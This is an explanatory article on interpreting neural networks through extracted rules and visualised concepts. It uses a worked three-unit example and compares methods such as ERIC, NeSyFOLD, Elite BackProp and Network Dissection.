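# Explaining a neural network by rules and coefficients on visualised concepts

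## Why a network's weights do not explain its behaviour

An artificial neural network is a program that uses a long series of multiplications and additions to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers in those multiplications, adjusting them example by example until the outputs fit a set of known answers. The finished network may sort photographs very well, but it contains only these numbers, often millions or billions of them, with none labelled to show what it represents.

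Some explanation methods try to name the values that arise inside a trained network as it processes an input. A researcher looks for the human concept that matches each value, usually by examining the pictures or passages that make the value large, and then describes how the values relate to the output, using if-then rules or a short list of coefficients. The finished explanation might read "crowds count for street, tree tops count against it". Determining how accurately such an explanation describes the network is a separate and harder problem.

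### Units, layers and logits

A network consists of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number (its bias) and passes the total through a fixed function f. The outcome is the unit's activation, the value the unit takes on one particular input. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every input, while the activations change with each photograph. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) names the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and the rectified linear unit (ReLU) as the most popular choices for the activation function f. The sigmoid maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. A ReLU leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

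Units form layers. The first layer receives the input, each later layer receives the activations of the one before it, and the last layer produces the output. The layers in between are "hidden", which means only that their activations are not part of the input or the output.

Networks for images mostly use convolutional filters, which some papers call kernels. A filter is a small window of weights that slides across the image and produces a grid of activations, one for each position. Averaging or summing the grid gives a single number per image. *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020), a method that extracts rules from filters, adds up the absolute values. Here, "unit" means either a filter or a single neuron.

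In a classifier, the last layer gives each class a score, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit is the network's answer. With only two classes, the difference between the logits determines the answer. A formula then turns the logits into probabilities. Language models also produce logits in their last layer, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes as unnormalised scores for the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next.

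### A network with three units

Take an invented network that sorts photographs into street and forest. Its last hidden layer has three ReLU units, one active on crowds, one on tree tops and one on grass, and they feed a single score, the street logit minus the forest logit:

score = 0.5 + 2.0 × crowd − 1.5 × tree tops − 1.0 × grass

A positive score means street. Six photographs give these values:

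| Image | Crowd | Tree tops | Grass | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.75 | street |
| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | street |
| C | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.3 | −1.7 | forest |
| D | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 | forest |
| E | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 | −0.65 | forest |
| F | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.65 | street |

A unit's contribution to the score is its activation multiplied by its weight to the output. In image B, the crowd unit contributes 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8, the tree tops unit −1.2 and the grass unit −0.2. Adding the constant 0.5 gives a score of 0.9, which corresponds to a probability of about 71 per cent for street.

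Even in this small table, the size of a unit's weight does not determine how much it contributes to the score. Crowd has the largest weight, but in image C it adds only 0.2, while tree tops subtracts 2.1. Grass has the smallest weight, but without its −0.9 in image D, the score would be 0.2 and the output would be street. In image F, the largest term is the constant, which belongs to no unit. A weight gives the effect of one step of activation, so a unit's contribution also depends on how many steps it is activated by a given photograph.

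### The same function with different weights

Units in a ReLU network cannot be ranked by their weights alone, because the size of a weight is partly arbitrary. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant, leaves the network's output unchanged.

Suppose the crowd unit takes input from two units in the layer before it, with weights 1.0 and 0.5 and a bias of −0.3, and both units have an activation of 0.8 on image B. The total is 0.8 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.9, as in the table. We can now double the crowd unit's incoming weights and bias, and halve its outgoing weight.

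| Crowd unit, image B | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights | 1.0 and 0.5 | 2.0 and 1.0 |
| Bias | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Activation | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Weight to the score | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Contribution | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The contribution for image B stays at 1.8. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z), so the doubled activation and the halved weight cancel on every input. The proof in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) is little more than this identity written out for a unit in any layer. The same holds for a filter, since doubling every number in its grid doubles the average.

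Crowd has the largest weight in the original network. In the rescaled network, tree tops has the largest weight in magnitude, at −1.5 against 1.0 for crowd, but the two networks give every possible photograph the same score. If the factor were 1,000 instead of 2, the crowd weight would fall to 0.002, and a reader of the weights would probably dismiss the unit as noise. Rescaling cannot change a weight's sign, because the factor c must be positive, so a unit that counts for street will still count for it.

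Every hidden unit in a ReLU network can be rescaled without changing the network's behaviour. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives the general form, in which each hidden unit has a positive factor and the inputs and outputs have a fixed factor of 1. Each weight is multiplied by the factor of the unit it enters and divided by the factor of the unit it leaves. A network with a thousand hidden units therefore has a thousand scales that its behaviour does not determine.

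Reordering the units adds a second ambiguity. If the crowd and grass units swap places and take their incoming and outgoing weights with them, the list 2.0, −1.5, −1.0 becomes −1.0, −1.5, 2.0, but the function stays the same. Three units can be ordered in six ways, and ten in more than three and a half million. Unlike the rescaling, reordering also preserves the function with the sigmoid. Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, concludes from the two symmetries that comparing parameters directly does not reliably measure whether two networks do the same thing.

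Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, tested how rescaling affects pruning, the removal of units that a network can do without. One existing pruning method ranks units by the variance of their activations and discards those that vary least. Asiaee rescaled a network's units by factors between 0.01 and 100, which left its function unchanged, and compared the units the method kept before and after. The overlap was 0.35 (on a scale where 1 means identical sets), compared with about one third for sets drawn at random. Ranking units by the variance multiplied by the squared size of their outgoing weights kept the same units every time.

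The invented network reproduces the effect on a small scale. Over the six images, the variance of the activation is 0.35 for tree tops, 0.19 for crowd and 0.09 for grass, so a method that kept only the unit with the highest variance would keep tree tops. Doubling the crowd unit raises its variance to 0.77, and the method would keep crowd instead. Multiplying the variance by the squared weight gives 0.79, 0.77 and 0.09 in both versions. The activation alone is as arbitrary as the weight alone, and only their product has a fixed meaning. Asiaee's factors prove that a score based on activation alone can change completely while the behaviour it is meant to describe stays the same. They were a deliberate stress test, so they do not show how much two ordinary training runs would differ.

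Kutomanov's procedure fixes the scale of the weights by convention. It gives every unit's incoming weights a standard length, moves the compensating factor into the next layer, and then matches units across networks by the inputs on which they are active. This makes the weights comparable, and reading them is useful in some settings, but they still have no labels for what they represent.

### Concepts, rules and fidelity

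In this literature, a concept is a property that people can name and recognise in an input, such as "grass" in a photograph or "French text" in a document. In *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) treat the single neuron or filter as the smallest part of a network that can represent a concept, though a whole layer can also represent one. Researchers usually link a unit to a concept by activation visualisation, which uses the unit's strongest inputs, heatmaps or synthetic images to show what makes it active. Townsend and colleagues look at the training images on which a filter is most active, then label the filter. In the invented network, this would mean looking at images A and B for the first unit, E and C for the second, and D and C for the third.

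Rule extraction builds if-then rules that reproduce a trained network's behaviour. A crude rule for the invented network would be "if crowd is above 0.5, then street; otherwise forest". Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the idea to Gallant's work at the end of the 1980s, which used a neural network as an expert system's knowledge base and extracted rules to explain the system's inferences. By 1995 there were enough methods for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) to classify them in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. The field still uses their classification, and its best-known part sorts methods by how much of the network's interior they examine.

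- **Pedagogical** methods treat the network as a sealed box and relate its outputs directly to its inputs. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, gave an example in TREPAN, an algorithm that puts queries to a network and builds a decision tree from the answers.
- **Decompositional** methods extract rules for each hidden and output unit and then join them together. For the invented network, one set of rules would state when the crowd unit is active, and another would state what an active crowd unit does to the score.
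- **Eclectic** methods combine the two approaches. In the wording that Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, quote from the survey, they use knowledge of the architecture or the weights "to complement a symbolic learning algorithm".

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, assigned each unit a range of permitted activations and propagated those ranges through the weights, layer by layer, to prove that no input covered by a rule could fall into the opposite class. Zhou classifies this method as pedagogical, presumably because the finished rules relate inputs to outputs, although the proof depends on the weights throughout.

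Thrun's experiment also shows how many rules an exact explanation can need. He trained a network on the movements of a robot arm with five joints and extracted rules for which positions were safe. The first ten rules covered 30.2 per cent of the possible positions, and 10,000 rules covered 84.4 per cent. Each rule was provably correct for the network, but nobody can read 10,000 of them, and Thrun doubted that compact and accurate rules exist for every network.

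Most methods produce rules that only approximate the network's behaviour. Fidelity measures how close the approximation is, as the share of inputs on which the explanation and the network give the same output. For example, the rule "if crowd is above 0.5, then street" matches the network on images A, B, C and D. The rule gives street for E and forest for F, but the network gives forest for E and street for F, so the rule's fidelity is four out of six, or 67 per cent.

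Accuracy, by contrast, is the share of inputs on which the output is correct. Suppose that E is a photograph of a tree-lined street and that the network is right about the other five. The network and the rule then both have an accuracy of five out of six, but the rule's fidelity to the network is only four out of six. Changing the rule to give forest for E would raise its fidelity to five out of six and lower its accuracy to four. Zhou described this conflict in general terms and argued that someone who wants a readable classifier should ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to know how the network works should ignore accuracy. Explanation is the second purpose, so fidelity is the relevant measure, even though a rule can produce the same outputs as the network by computing them differently.

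Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output. For example, image B was classified as street because crowd contributed 1.8 and the other two units subtracted a total of 1.4. A global explanation describes the network as a whole, as the rule about crowds does. LIME, a widely used local method, slightly alters a single input many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. Sawant and Krejčí stress that its findings hold only around that input. Ras and colleagues judge local explanations more faithful than global ones, which is plausible, since a rule for inputs close to one photograph has fewer exceptions than a rule for every possible photograph. However, even many local explanations may not together explain the network as a whole.

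An explanation in concepts therefore has to state how the units affect the output, in a form that does not depend on an arbitrary scale, and give evidence of what each unit stands for. Contributions do not depend on the scale, and neither do rules whose thresholds move with the unit (after the doubling above, "crowd above 0.5" has to become "crowd above 1.0"). Lee and colleagues distinguish two sources of evidence for what a unit stands for: comparing its activations with examples of the concept, and intervening, which means deliberately changing the input or the activation and measuring the effect. Units in a real network, unlike those in the invented one, do not come with names, and Thrun warned that hidden units typically do not represent clear logical entities. If the "crowd" unit were in fact active on parked cars, the numbers in the tables and the rule's fidelity of 67 per cent would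 not change, but the sentence "crowds count for street" would be false.

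## Extracting rules from the activations of internal units

The rule "if crowd is above 0.5, then street" contains a cut-off that is absent from the invented network, which multiplies the crowd activation by 2.0 at every level. A rule's conditions must be true or false, but activations vary by degree, so a method that builds rules over units must first convert each activation to a yes or a no. This step, called binarisation, permanently discards information.

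### What a threshold discards

Binarisation compares an activation with a threshold and keeps only the result of the comparison. "The crowd unit is active" then becomes a predicate, true of some photographs and false of others. With a threshold of 0.5 for all three units, the six photographs from the previous section reduce to these patterns:

| Image | Crowd | Tree tops | Grass | Network's output |
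|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | on | off | off | street |
| B | on | on | off | street |
| C | off | on | off | forest |
| D | off | off | on | forest |
| E | on | on | off | forest |
| F | off | off | off | street |

Images B and E have the same pattern, but the network's output is street for B and forest for E. In B, crowd's contribution outweighs that of tree tops. In E, crowd adds only 1.2 and tree tops subtracts 2.25. The output depends on these amounts, which the table no longer contains. Any rule over the three predicates must give B and E the same answer, so it differs from the network on one of them. Its fidelity on these images is therefore at most five out of six, regardless of the rule's length or the algorithm that finds it.

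The same calculation gives the highest fidelity that any rule over a given set of predicates can have on a given set of inputs. It groups the inputs by which predicates are on or off, counts the inputs in each group that have the group's most common output, and divides the sum of these counts by the total number of inputs.

The rule "street if neither tree tops nor grass, otherwise forest" reaches the limit in the invented network, with B as its only error. It omits crowds, even though crowd makes the largest contribution in both A and B. At least one other rule set has the same score.

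### How ERIC builds its rules

ERIC, Townsend and colleagues' method, starts from a trained convolutional network and leaves its weights unchanged. It passes all the training images through the network and, for each image, records the l1 norm (the sum of absolute values) of each filter's activations. Townsend and colleagues also tried the l2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), but the l1 norm gave higher fidelity in early tests.

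A filter is "on" for an image if its norm is above a threshold, which is the mean of that filter's norms over the training images. Rescaling a filter also rescales its threshold, so the rules do not change. In the invented network, the means over the six images are 0.5 for crowd, 0.68 for tree tops and 0.27 for grass. These thresholds switch grass on in image C, but B and E still share a pattern.

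ERIC then fits a decision tree that predicts the network's outputs from the on/off values. It fits the tree to these outputs instead of the correct labels to improve fidelity to the network. At each step, the algorithm splits the images by the filter that best separates the outputs, as measured by the Gini index, which is the chance that two random draws from a group have different outputs.

The six invented photographs have a Gini index of 0.5, since three are streets and three are forests. With thresholds of 0.5, splitting by crowd or by tree tops lowers the average index of the two resulting groups to 0.44. Splitting by grass lowers it to 0.40, because the only image with grass on is a forest, so the tree splits by grass first. Among the other five images, splitting by tree tops lowers the index to 0.27, compared with 0.47 for crowd. If the tree stops here, it gives the images with tree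 tops on (B, C and E) their majority output, forest, and gives A and F street. The paths of the tree give the rule "street if neither tree tops nor grass, otherwise forest".

In ERIC, every path from the top of the tree to an end point becomes a rule. The number of paths is limited by a maximum depth and by the minimum share of the parent group's images that a branch must hold before the tree may split it further. ERIC then simplifies the rules. Suppose the tree above had also split B, C and E by crowd, and both branches had ended in forest. One rule would require crowd and the other its absence, but both would conclude forest, so ERIC would merge them into one rule without the crowd condition.

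After extracting the rules, Townsend and colleagues labelled each filter that appeared in them, using the ten training images that activated it most strongly. Rule extraction therefore also selects which filters to inspect, which matters in a layer with hundreds of them. The procedure assumes that each filter represents one concept, which is not true of polysemantic units.

ERIC can also extract rules from layers before the last convolutional layer. It fits trees that predict whether each filter is on from the filters in the previous layer, then chains the resulting rules together up to the output. Everything before the first binarised layer remains an ordinary network. Townsend and colleagues therefore describe ERIC as mostly decompositional and partly pedagogical.

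### ERIC on road scenes

Townsend and colleagues tested ERIC on VGG16, a standard image network with 13 convolutional layers. They took five classes from Places365, a large collection of labelled scenes: desert road, driveway, forest road, highway and street. These give ten possible combinations of three classes, and they trained a separate network from scratch for each. The best settings were a tree of depth five over the 512 filters of the last convolutional layer. Four of the ten tasks show the range of results on test images:

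| Classes | Network accuracy (%) | Rule accuracy (%) | Number of rules | Literals used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, forest, street | 94.7 | 90.3 | 25 | 33 |
| Desert, forest, highway | 81.5 | 81.4 | 36 | 48 |
| Driveway, forest, highway | 83.0 | 81.0 | 31 | 47 |
| Driveway, forest, street | 90.9 | 69.6 | 33 | 47 |

A literal is a predicate or its negation, so the first program needs labels for at most 33 of the 512 filters. Across all ten tasks, the rules lost an average of about ten percentage points of accuracy, with losses ranging from almost nothing to 21 points. Every task had three classes, so the number of classes cannot explain this variation.

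These figures compare each answer with the correct label, so they give only bounds on fidelity. On driveway, forest and street, the network and the rules disagree on at least 21.3 per cent of the images, so fidelity is at most 78.7 per cent. On desert, forest and highway, the two accuracies are nearly equal, but fidelity could be as low as about 63 per cent if the network and the rules never misclassified the same image.

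The rules are short enough to read. The first rule for desert, forest and street scenes, with its labels filled in, is "crowd and not grass → street". Another concludes that the image shows a desert road if the grass filter is active and three different tree filters are inactive. Townsend and colleagues point out that inferring a street from a crowd and a lack of grass is reasonable for a network that has seen only these three kinds of scene, though it wouldn't be in general.

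They also show three photographs that the network and the rules misclassified in the same way. One is a forest road with few trees and some grass at the roadside. The grass filter was on and the tree filters were off, and both the network and the rule classified the scene as a desert road. Shared errors are better evidence of fidelity than shared correct answers, since any two accurate classifiers agree on most easy images. But three selected photographs cannot establish how often the errors coincide.

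Deeper trees improved both accuracy and fidelity but made the programs longer. Later layers generally gave better rules than earlier ones, although layer 10 was an exception. Layers 10 and 13 both feed into a pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of a grid. Townsend and colleagues suspect that pooling before binarisation helps.

Chaining rules through several layers was much less successful. As the program was extended backwards from layer 13 to layer 8, its accuracy fell and its size grew exponentially, even with stricter limits on branching. Each extra layer adds another round of binarisation, and the errors carry through to later layers. A readable ERIC program therefore covers the last stage of the computation and does not explain how the network arrived at "crowd" or "grass".

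### Default rules with exceptions

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, kept the idea of rules over on/off filters but changed both the threshold and the rule learner. They use the l2 norm of each filter's grid and set the threshold at 0.6 times the mean plus 0.7 times the standard deviation. Applied to the invented network, the formula separates B from E:

| Thresholds | Crowd | Tree tops | Grass | Highest possible fidelity |
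|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5 of 6 |
| Mean, as in ERIC | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 5 of 6 |
| NeSyFOLD's formula | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 6 of 6 |

Tree tops is now off in B, by a margin of 0.02, and "street if neither tree tops nor grass" matches the network on all six images. This match would not hold on a larger collection. A photograph with activations of 0.1 for crowd, 0.8 for tree tops and 0.3 for grass has a score of −0.8, so the network's output is forest. But all three units are off under NeSyFOLD's thresholds, as they are for image F, which is a street, so the rule labels the photograph a street too. Moving the thresholds changes which images get the same on/off values, but a few such values cannot reproduce a sum of graded contributions for every input.

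NeSyFOLD's rule learner, FOLD-SE-M, produces default rules with exceptions, such as "X flies if X is a bird, unless X is a penguin". It first looks for conditions that cover many examples of a class and few of other classes. If the rule still covers some wrong examples, it swaps the roles of the right and wrong examples and repeats the procedure to learn an exception, which can have exceptions of its own. One setting limits the ratio of false positives to true positives that a default may cover, and another sets the minimum number of examples per rule. The rules form an ordered list, and the first one whose conditions hold decides the class.

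*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, prints the complete list of rules substituted for a network that separates bathrooms from bedrooms. One rule gives bedroom when the filter "bed7" is on, unless "bathtub1" is on while "bed1" and "bed5" are both off. A bathtub therefore does not block this rule if either "bed1" or "bed5" is on. The rules apply in order, so the fifth rule as printed, which gives bedroom if "bed3" is off, can never apply because the fourth gives bathroom under the same condition.

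For classification, the finished list takes the place of every layer after the last convolutional one. Padalkar and colleagues used a VGG16 that had already been trained on ImageNet, another large photograph collection, and trained it further on each task. They repeated each experiment five times. Their comparison with ERIC covers seven tasks, and it measures size by the total number of conditions in the rules:

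| Task | Network accuracy (%) | ERIC fidelity | NeSyFOLD fidelity | ERIC size | NeSyFOLD size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 97 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 52 | 28 |
| 3 rooms | 94 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 118 | 49 |
| Desert, forest, street | 96 | – | 0.94 | 127 | 26 |
| Desert, driveway, highway | 89 | – | 0.83 | 176 | 60 |
| 5 rooms | 85 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 171 | 131 |
| 10 rooms | 70 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 208 | 131 |
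| 43 traffic signs | 98 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 626 | 418 |

(The network accuracies are for NeSyFOLD's networks.)

Padalkar and colleagues report a mean fidelity of 0.78 for NeSyFOLD and 0.70 for ERIC, but NeSyFOLD's mean includes two road tasks on which it did well and for which ERIC has no fidelity figure. On the five tasks with figures for both methods, the means are about 0.73 and 0.70, so more than half of NeSyFOLD's apparent advantage comes from the difference in tasks.

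Even the smaller difference cannot be attributed to the rule learner alone, because the two methods were applied to different trained networks. ERIC's code is proprietary, so Padalkar and colleagues copied its results from the published papers. On desert, driveway and highway, NeSyFOLD's rules are about four points more accurate than ERIC's (79 against 75 per cent). But NeSyFOLD's network was also about five points more accurate, and its rules lost slightly more accuracy relative to their own network than ERIC's did.

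The earlier version also reports results on ERIC's other eight road tasks. NeSyFOLD's rules were more accurate on six of them, including the driveway, forest and street task, where they reached 85 per cent and ERIC's reached 70. ERIC's rules were more accurate on the desert, forest and highway task and the driveway, forest and highway task, the two on which ERIC had lost the least accuracy. NeSyFOLD's rule sets were much smaller on all eight tasks, with 38 to 82 conditions against 167 to 197, so the reduction in size is better supported than the improvement in accuracy.

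NeSyFOLD's fidelity falls from 0.93 with two rooms to 0.46 with ten, so the ten-room rules match the network's answer less than half the time. Fidelity was this low even though FOLD-SE-M learned the ten-room rules only from the 10 per cent of images in each class that the network classified most confidently. The other images were left out because they made the on/off patterns too noisy.

Padalkar and colleagues attribute the decline to the number of filters, because more classes require more filters and binarising each one loses information. The traffic sign results fit this explanation less well, since fidelity was 0.75 with 43 classes. The network was also far more accurate on signs than on ten classes of room (98 against 70 per cent). When two classes have similar scores, a small loss of information can reverse the answer, so how clearly the network separates the classes probably matters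 at least as much as how many there are.

### Training a network to suit its rules

In the bathroom and bedroom list, seven of the ten filters are labelled "bed". Several filters respond to much the same thing at different strengths, and the rules have to combine them. In *Elite BackProp*, Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi tried to remove this redundancy during training so that fewer filters would need binarising afterwards.

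Elite BackProp keeps a running total, for each class, of every filter's activation on images of that class. The K filters with the highest totals form the class's elite. Ordinary training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Elite BackProp adds a penalty to the loss whenever a filter outside the elite is active on an image of the class:

penalty = λ × activation × (filter's total ÷ total of the weakest elite filter)

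The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero for elite filters and largest for filters just outside the elite, so training pushes each class towards a small group of strongly active filters. Different classes can share a filter, such as one for trees.

Kasioumis and colleagues trained VGG16 with and without the penalty, then fitted decision trees to the network's outputs as ERIC does, with a threshold of one standard deviation above the mean. They used three road scenes and six kinds of animal:

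| | Roads, ordinary | Roads, Elite BackProp | Animals, ordinary | Animals, Elite BackProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy (%) | 87.5 | 89.5 | 86.5 | 89.2 |
| Fidelity (%) | 82.4 | 89.9 | 57.7 | 72.7 |
| Filters in the rules | 44 | 12 | 54 | 26 |
| Number of rules | 56 | 36 | 63 | 32 |

Elite BackProp raised fidelity and reduced the size of the rule set, and the network became slightly more accurate. Having fewer active filters cannot be the whole explanation. On the road scenes, a penalty that keeps every filter's average activation low produced almost the same sparsity as Elite BackProp, but a fidelity of only 84.4 per cent. On the animals, a method that keeps the k strongest activations in a layer and sets the others to zero reached a fidelity of 71.2 per cent, although by the main measure it left the network hardly sparser than ordinary training did. Its rules needed 48 filters,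 nearly twice as many as with Elite BackProp.

In principle, training could evade the penalty by rescaling the penalised filters without changing the network's outputs. Kasioumis and colleagues therefore recommended also penalising the weights of the next layer. They left this extra penalty out of the main experiments to keep the comparison with other methods fair, and saw no significant difference in preliminary tests.

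The better rules describe a network retrained with Elite BackProp, which changed its filters. One filter responded to trees, roads and cyclists before retraining, but only to trees afterwards. Another went from responding to traffic signs and trees to responding only to traffic signs. Rules about the retrained filters are easier to read, but they do not explain the original network.

NeSyFOLD can also be used with Elite BackProp. Padalkar and colleagues retrained each of their networks this way for 50 passes through the data and extracted new rule lists. The average number of conditions fell from 120 to 36. Mean fidelity rose only from 0.78 to 0.80, and fidelity fell slightly on the two road tasks.

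Elite BackProp reduces the number of important filters, but their activations still take a range of values when the threshold is applied. *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (Padalkar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains the filters to be nearly binary from the start. It subtracts a fixed threshold from a filter's l2 norm and applies a sigmoid to the result. For each class, K filters have a target of 1 on images of that class, and the rest have a target of 0. Training reduces the ordinary classification loss together with a sparsity loss, which measures how far the sigmoid values are from these targets. After training, most sigmoid values are already close to 0 or 1, so rounding them discards little information.

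They compared several versions of the training on the seven tasks from NeSyFOLD. The averages were:

| Training | Network accuracy (%) | Rule accuracy (%) | Fidelity (%) | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite BackProp | 90 | 78 | 80 | 36 |
| Both losses, filters chosen by activation | 89 | 86 | 87 | 24 |
| Both losses, filters chosen at random | 90 | 87 | 87 | 17 |
| Sparsity loss alone, filters chosen at random | 26 | 79 | 24 | 14 |

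Training with both losses brought the rules to within about three points of the network's accuracy, compared with a gap of 12 points for Elite BackProp. With randomly chosen filters, fidelity on the ten-room task rose from 49 to 63 per cent. Choosing filters at random worked slightly better than selecting those already most active for each class. This suggests that the method depends little on what the filters represented beforehand, and that training gives them new roles.

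These roles also limit what the rules can explain. A filter's target depends only on the class of the image, so a perfectly trained "kitchen" filter would be on for every kitchen and off for every other room. A rule that predicts "kitchen" when this filter is on would then restate the classification without explaining it. In practice, the filters respond to recognisable parts of the scene. In one network, the top kitchen filter was most active on stoves and cabinets, and the top bedroom filter on beds. However, the loss rewards a filter for agreeing with the class, not for representing one separate concept within it.

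The last row of the table shows that rules can be accurate without being faithful to the network. This network was trained without a classification loss, so its output layer never learned to classify and its accuracy stayed at chance, which is 50 per cent with two classes and 10 per cent with ten. The rules built on its filters were still right 79 per cent of the time. Padalkar and colleagues call this version a stand-alone model that does not follow the original network at all.

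FOLD-SE-M must have learned from the correct labels, because rules fitted to the outputs of a network with 26 per cent accuracy could hardly have reached 79 per cent. ERIC and Elite BackProp instead fit their trees to the network's outputs. On the four smallest tasks, the rules from the best version were one point more accurate than the network, so they must have disagreed with it on some images. Padalkar and colleagues recommend training with both losses "when high fidelity to the original model is required", but the original model here is the network trained with the sparsity loss. None of the reported fidelities was measured against a network trained in the ordinary way.

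Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, have no convolutional filters to binarise. NeSyViT, a 2025 method that Sawant and Krejčí describe in their survey, replaces the final classification layer with a trained sparse layer of concepts and extracts rules from that layer, so these rules also describe a modified network.

### Starting from the concepts

The methods so far build rules over units and then try to name the units. One can also choose the concepts first, train a small detector for each one on the network's activations, and then reason over the detectors' outputs. This leaves the network unchanged, and a concept no longer has to match a single unit.

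de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, tested this on drawings of trains. They trained three networks, each to recognise one type of train, with an accuracy of about 99 per cent. They also wrote an ontology, a set of logical definitions that connects the types to visible parts. A passenger car, for example, is a wagon with at least one circle inside. A "war train" has a reinforced car and a passenger car, and every war train is of type A.

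For each concept, they trained a "mapping network" to detect from the main network's activations whether the concept was present in the image. Some mapping networks had a single neuron and others had three small layers. Each was trained on 800 labelled images, with another 200 used to choose between versions and 1,000 for testing.

The detectors worked best for concepts that were relevant to the main network's task. In the ontology, a concept is relevant to a type of train if learning that it is present can, in some situation, settle whether the train is of that type. Reinforced cars are relevant to type A, and the detector for them was most accurate on the network for type A. Open-roofed cars are relevant to none of the three types, and the detectors for them were unreliable on every network. When labelled examples were scarce, the mapping networks generally outperformed convolutional networks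 trained on the images, so the concepts must have been easier to extract from the activations than from the pixels.

A detector that reads several units at once can preserve comparisons between them that are lost when each unit is thresholded separately. In the invented network, a detector for "more tree tops than crowd" would be off for B (0.8 against 0.9) and on for E (1.5 against 0.6). The single rule "forest if there is more tree tops than crowd, otherwise street" matches the network on all six images. However, the detector now does part of the calculation that the rule was supposed to explain.

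To justify an output, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite search for a smallest set of definitions from the ontology that, together with the detected concepts, logically implies it. If the detectors find a reinforced car and a passenger car, the definitions imply a war train and therefore type A. People wrote these rules to define the types, rather than extracting them from the network, and the logic would yield the same justification for any network with the same detected concepts and output.

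Ferreira and colleagues (2022) also use mapping networks but learn the logical theory instead of starting from a complete ontology. Padalkar and colleagues briefly describe this method and object that the user has to supply several extra neural networks.

Learning the rules would remove the dependence on a hand-written theory, but the detectors could still find concepts that the main network does not need. Length is not part of the definition of type C, yet a detector could recognise long trains from the type C network's activations, because most type C trains in the training images were long. The network may have used length as a shortcut, or it may have encoded length without using it. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite accept that their justifications need not match the network's internal process, and compare them to people's explanations of their own thinking, which can be plausible and useful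 without being literal descriptions. This standard is weaker than the one ERIC's trees are fitted to, because a justification can be plausible even if the network reached its output in another way.

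## Naming units by visualising what activates them

A person or another program chooses the words in a rule such as ERIC's "crowd and not grass → street" after the rule is extracted, by examining what makes each filter active. A wrong name doesn't change the rule's fidelity, so the names need separate evidence.

### Strongest inputs, heatmaps and synthetic images

The simplest way to name a unit is to look at the images that activate it most strongly, as Townsend and colleagues did. Choosing a name this way is difficult because a photograph contains many things. Images A and B, which most strongly activate the invented network's first unit, might both show shopfronts and parked cars as well as crowds.

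A heatmap narrows the choice of name by showing where in the image the unit responds. For a convolutional filter, the heatmap is its grid of activations enlarged to the size of the image. Units near the output often have only one value per image, so the Grad-CAM method uses the grids of an earlier layer instead. It calculates how much a small increase in each grid would raise the unit's activation, then adds the grids together using these amounts as weights.

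A third method, often called feature visualisation, creates an image instead of searching for one. It starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Unlike a photograph, the resulting image has no incidental background, but it can be hard to interpret. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which people struggled to make sense of such images.

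### Overlap with labelled regions

With all three methods, a viewer still has to name the unit. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaces the viewer with a calculation. It combines several image collections into one, called Broden, which labels more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels a concept occupies.

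For each filter, Bau and colleagues found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in all images. They enlarged the filter's grid to the size of each image and kept the pixels above the threshold as the filter's region. They then compared this region with the region of every concept, using a score called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = pixels in both regions ÷ pixels in at least one of them

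Both counts cover the whole collection. The IoU is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues counted a filter as a detector for a concept if the IoU was above 0.04, and named the filter after the concept with the highest IoU.

Suppose the invented network's crowd unit has a region of 1,000 pixels, of which 400 fall on crowds, 500 on road surface and 100 on other things. Crowds cover 600 pixels in the whole collection and road surface covers 9,000.

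| Concept | Pixels in both | Pixels in at least one | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 400 | 1,200 | 0.33 |
| Road | 500 | 9,500 | 0.05 |

The unit gets the name "crowd" because it covers most of the crowds and only a small fraction of the road, even though more of its region lies on road than on crowds. It also passes the cut-off for road, which shows how weak a match of 0.04 can be.

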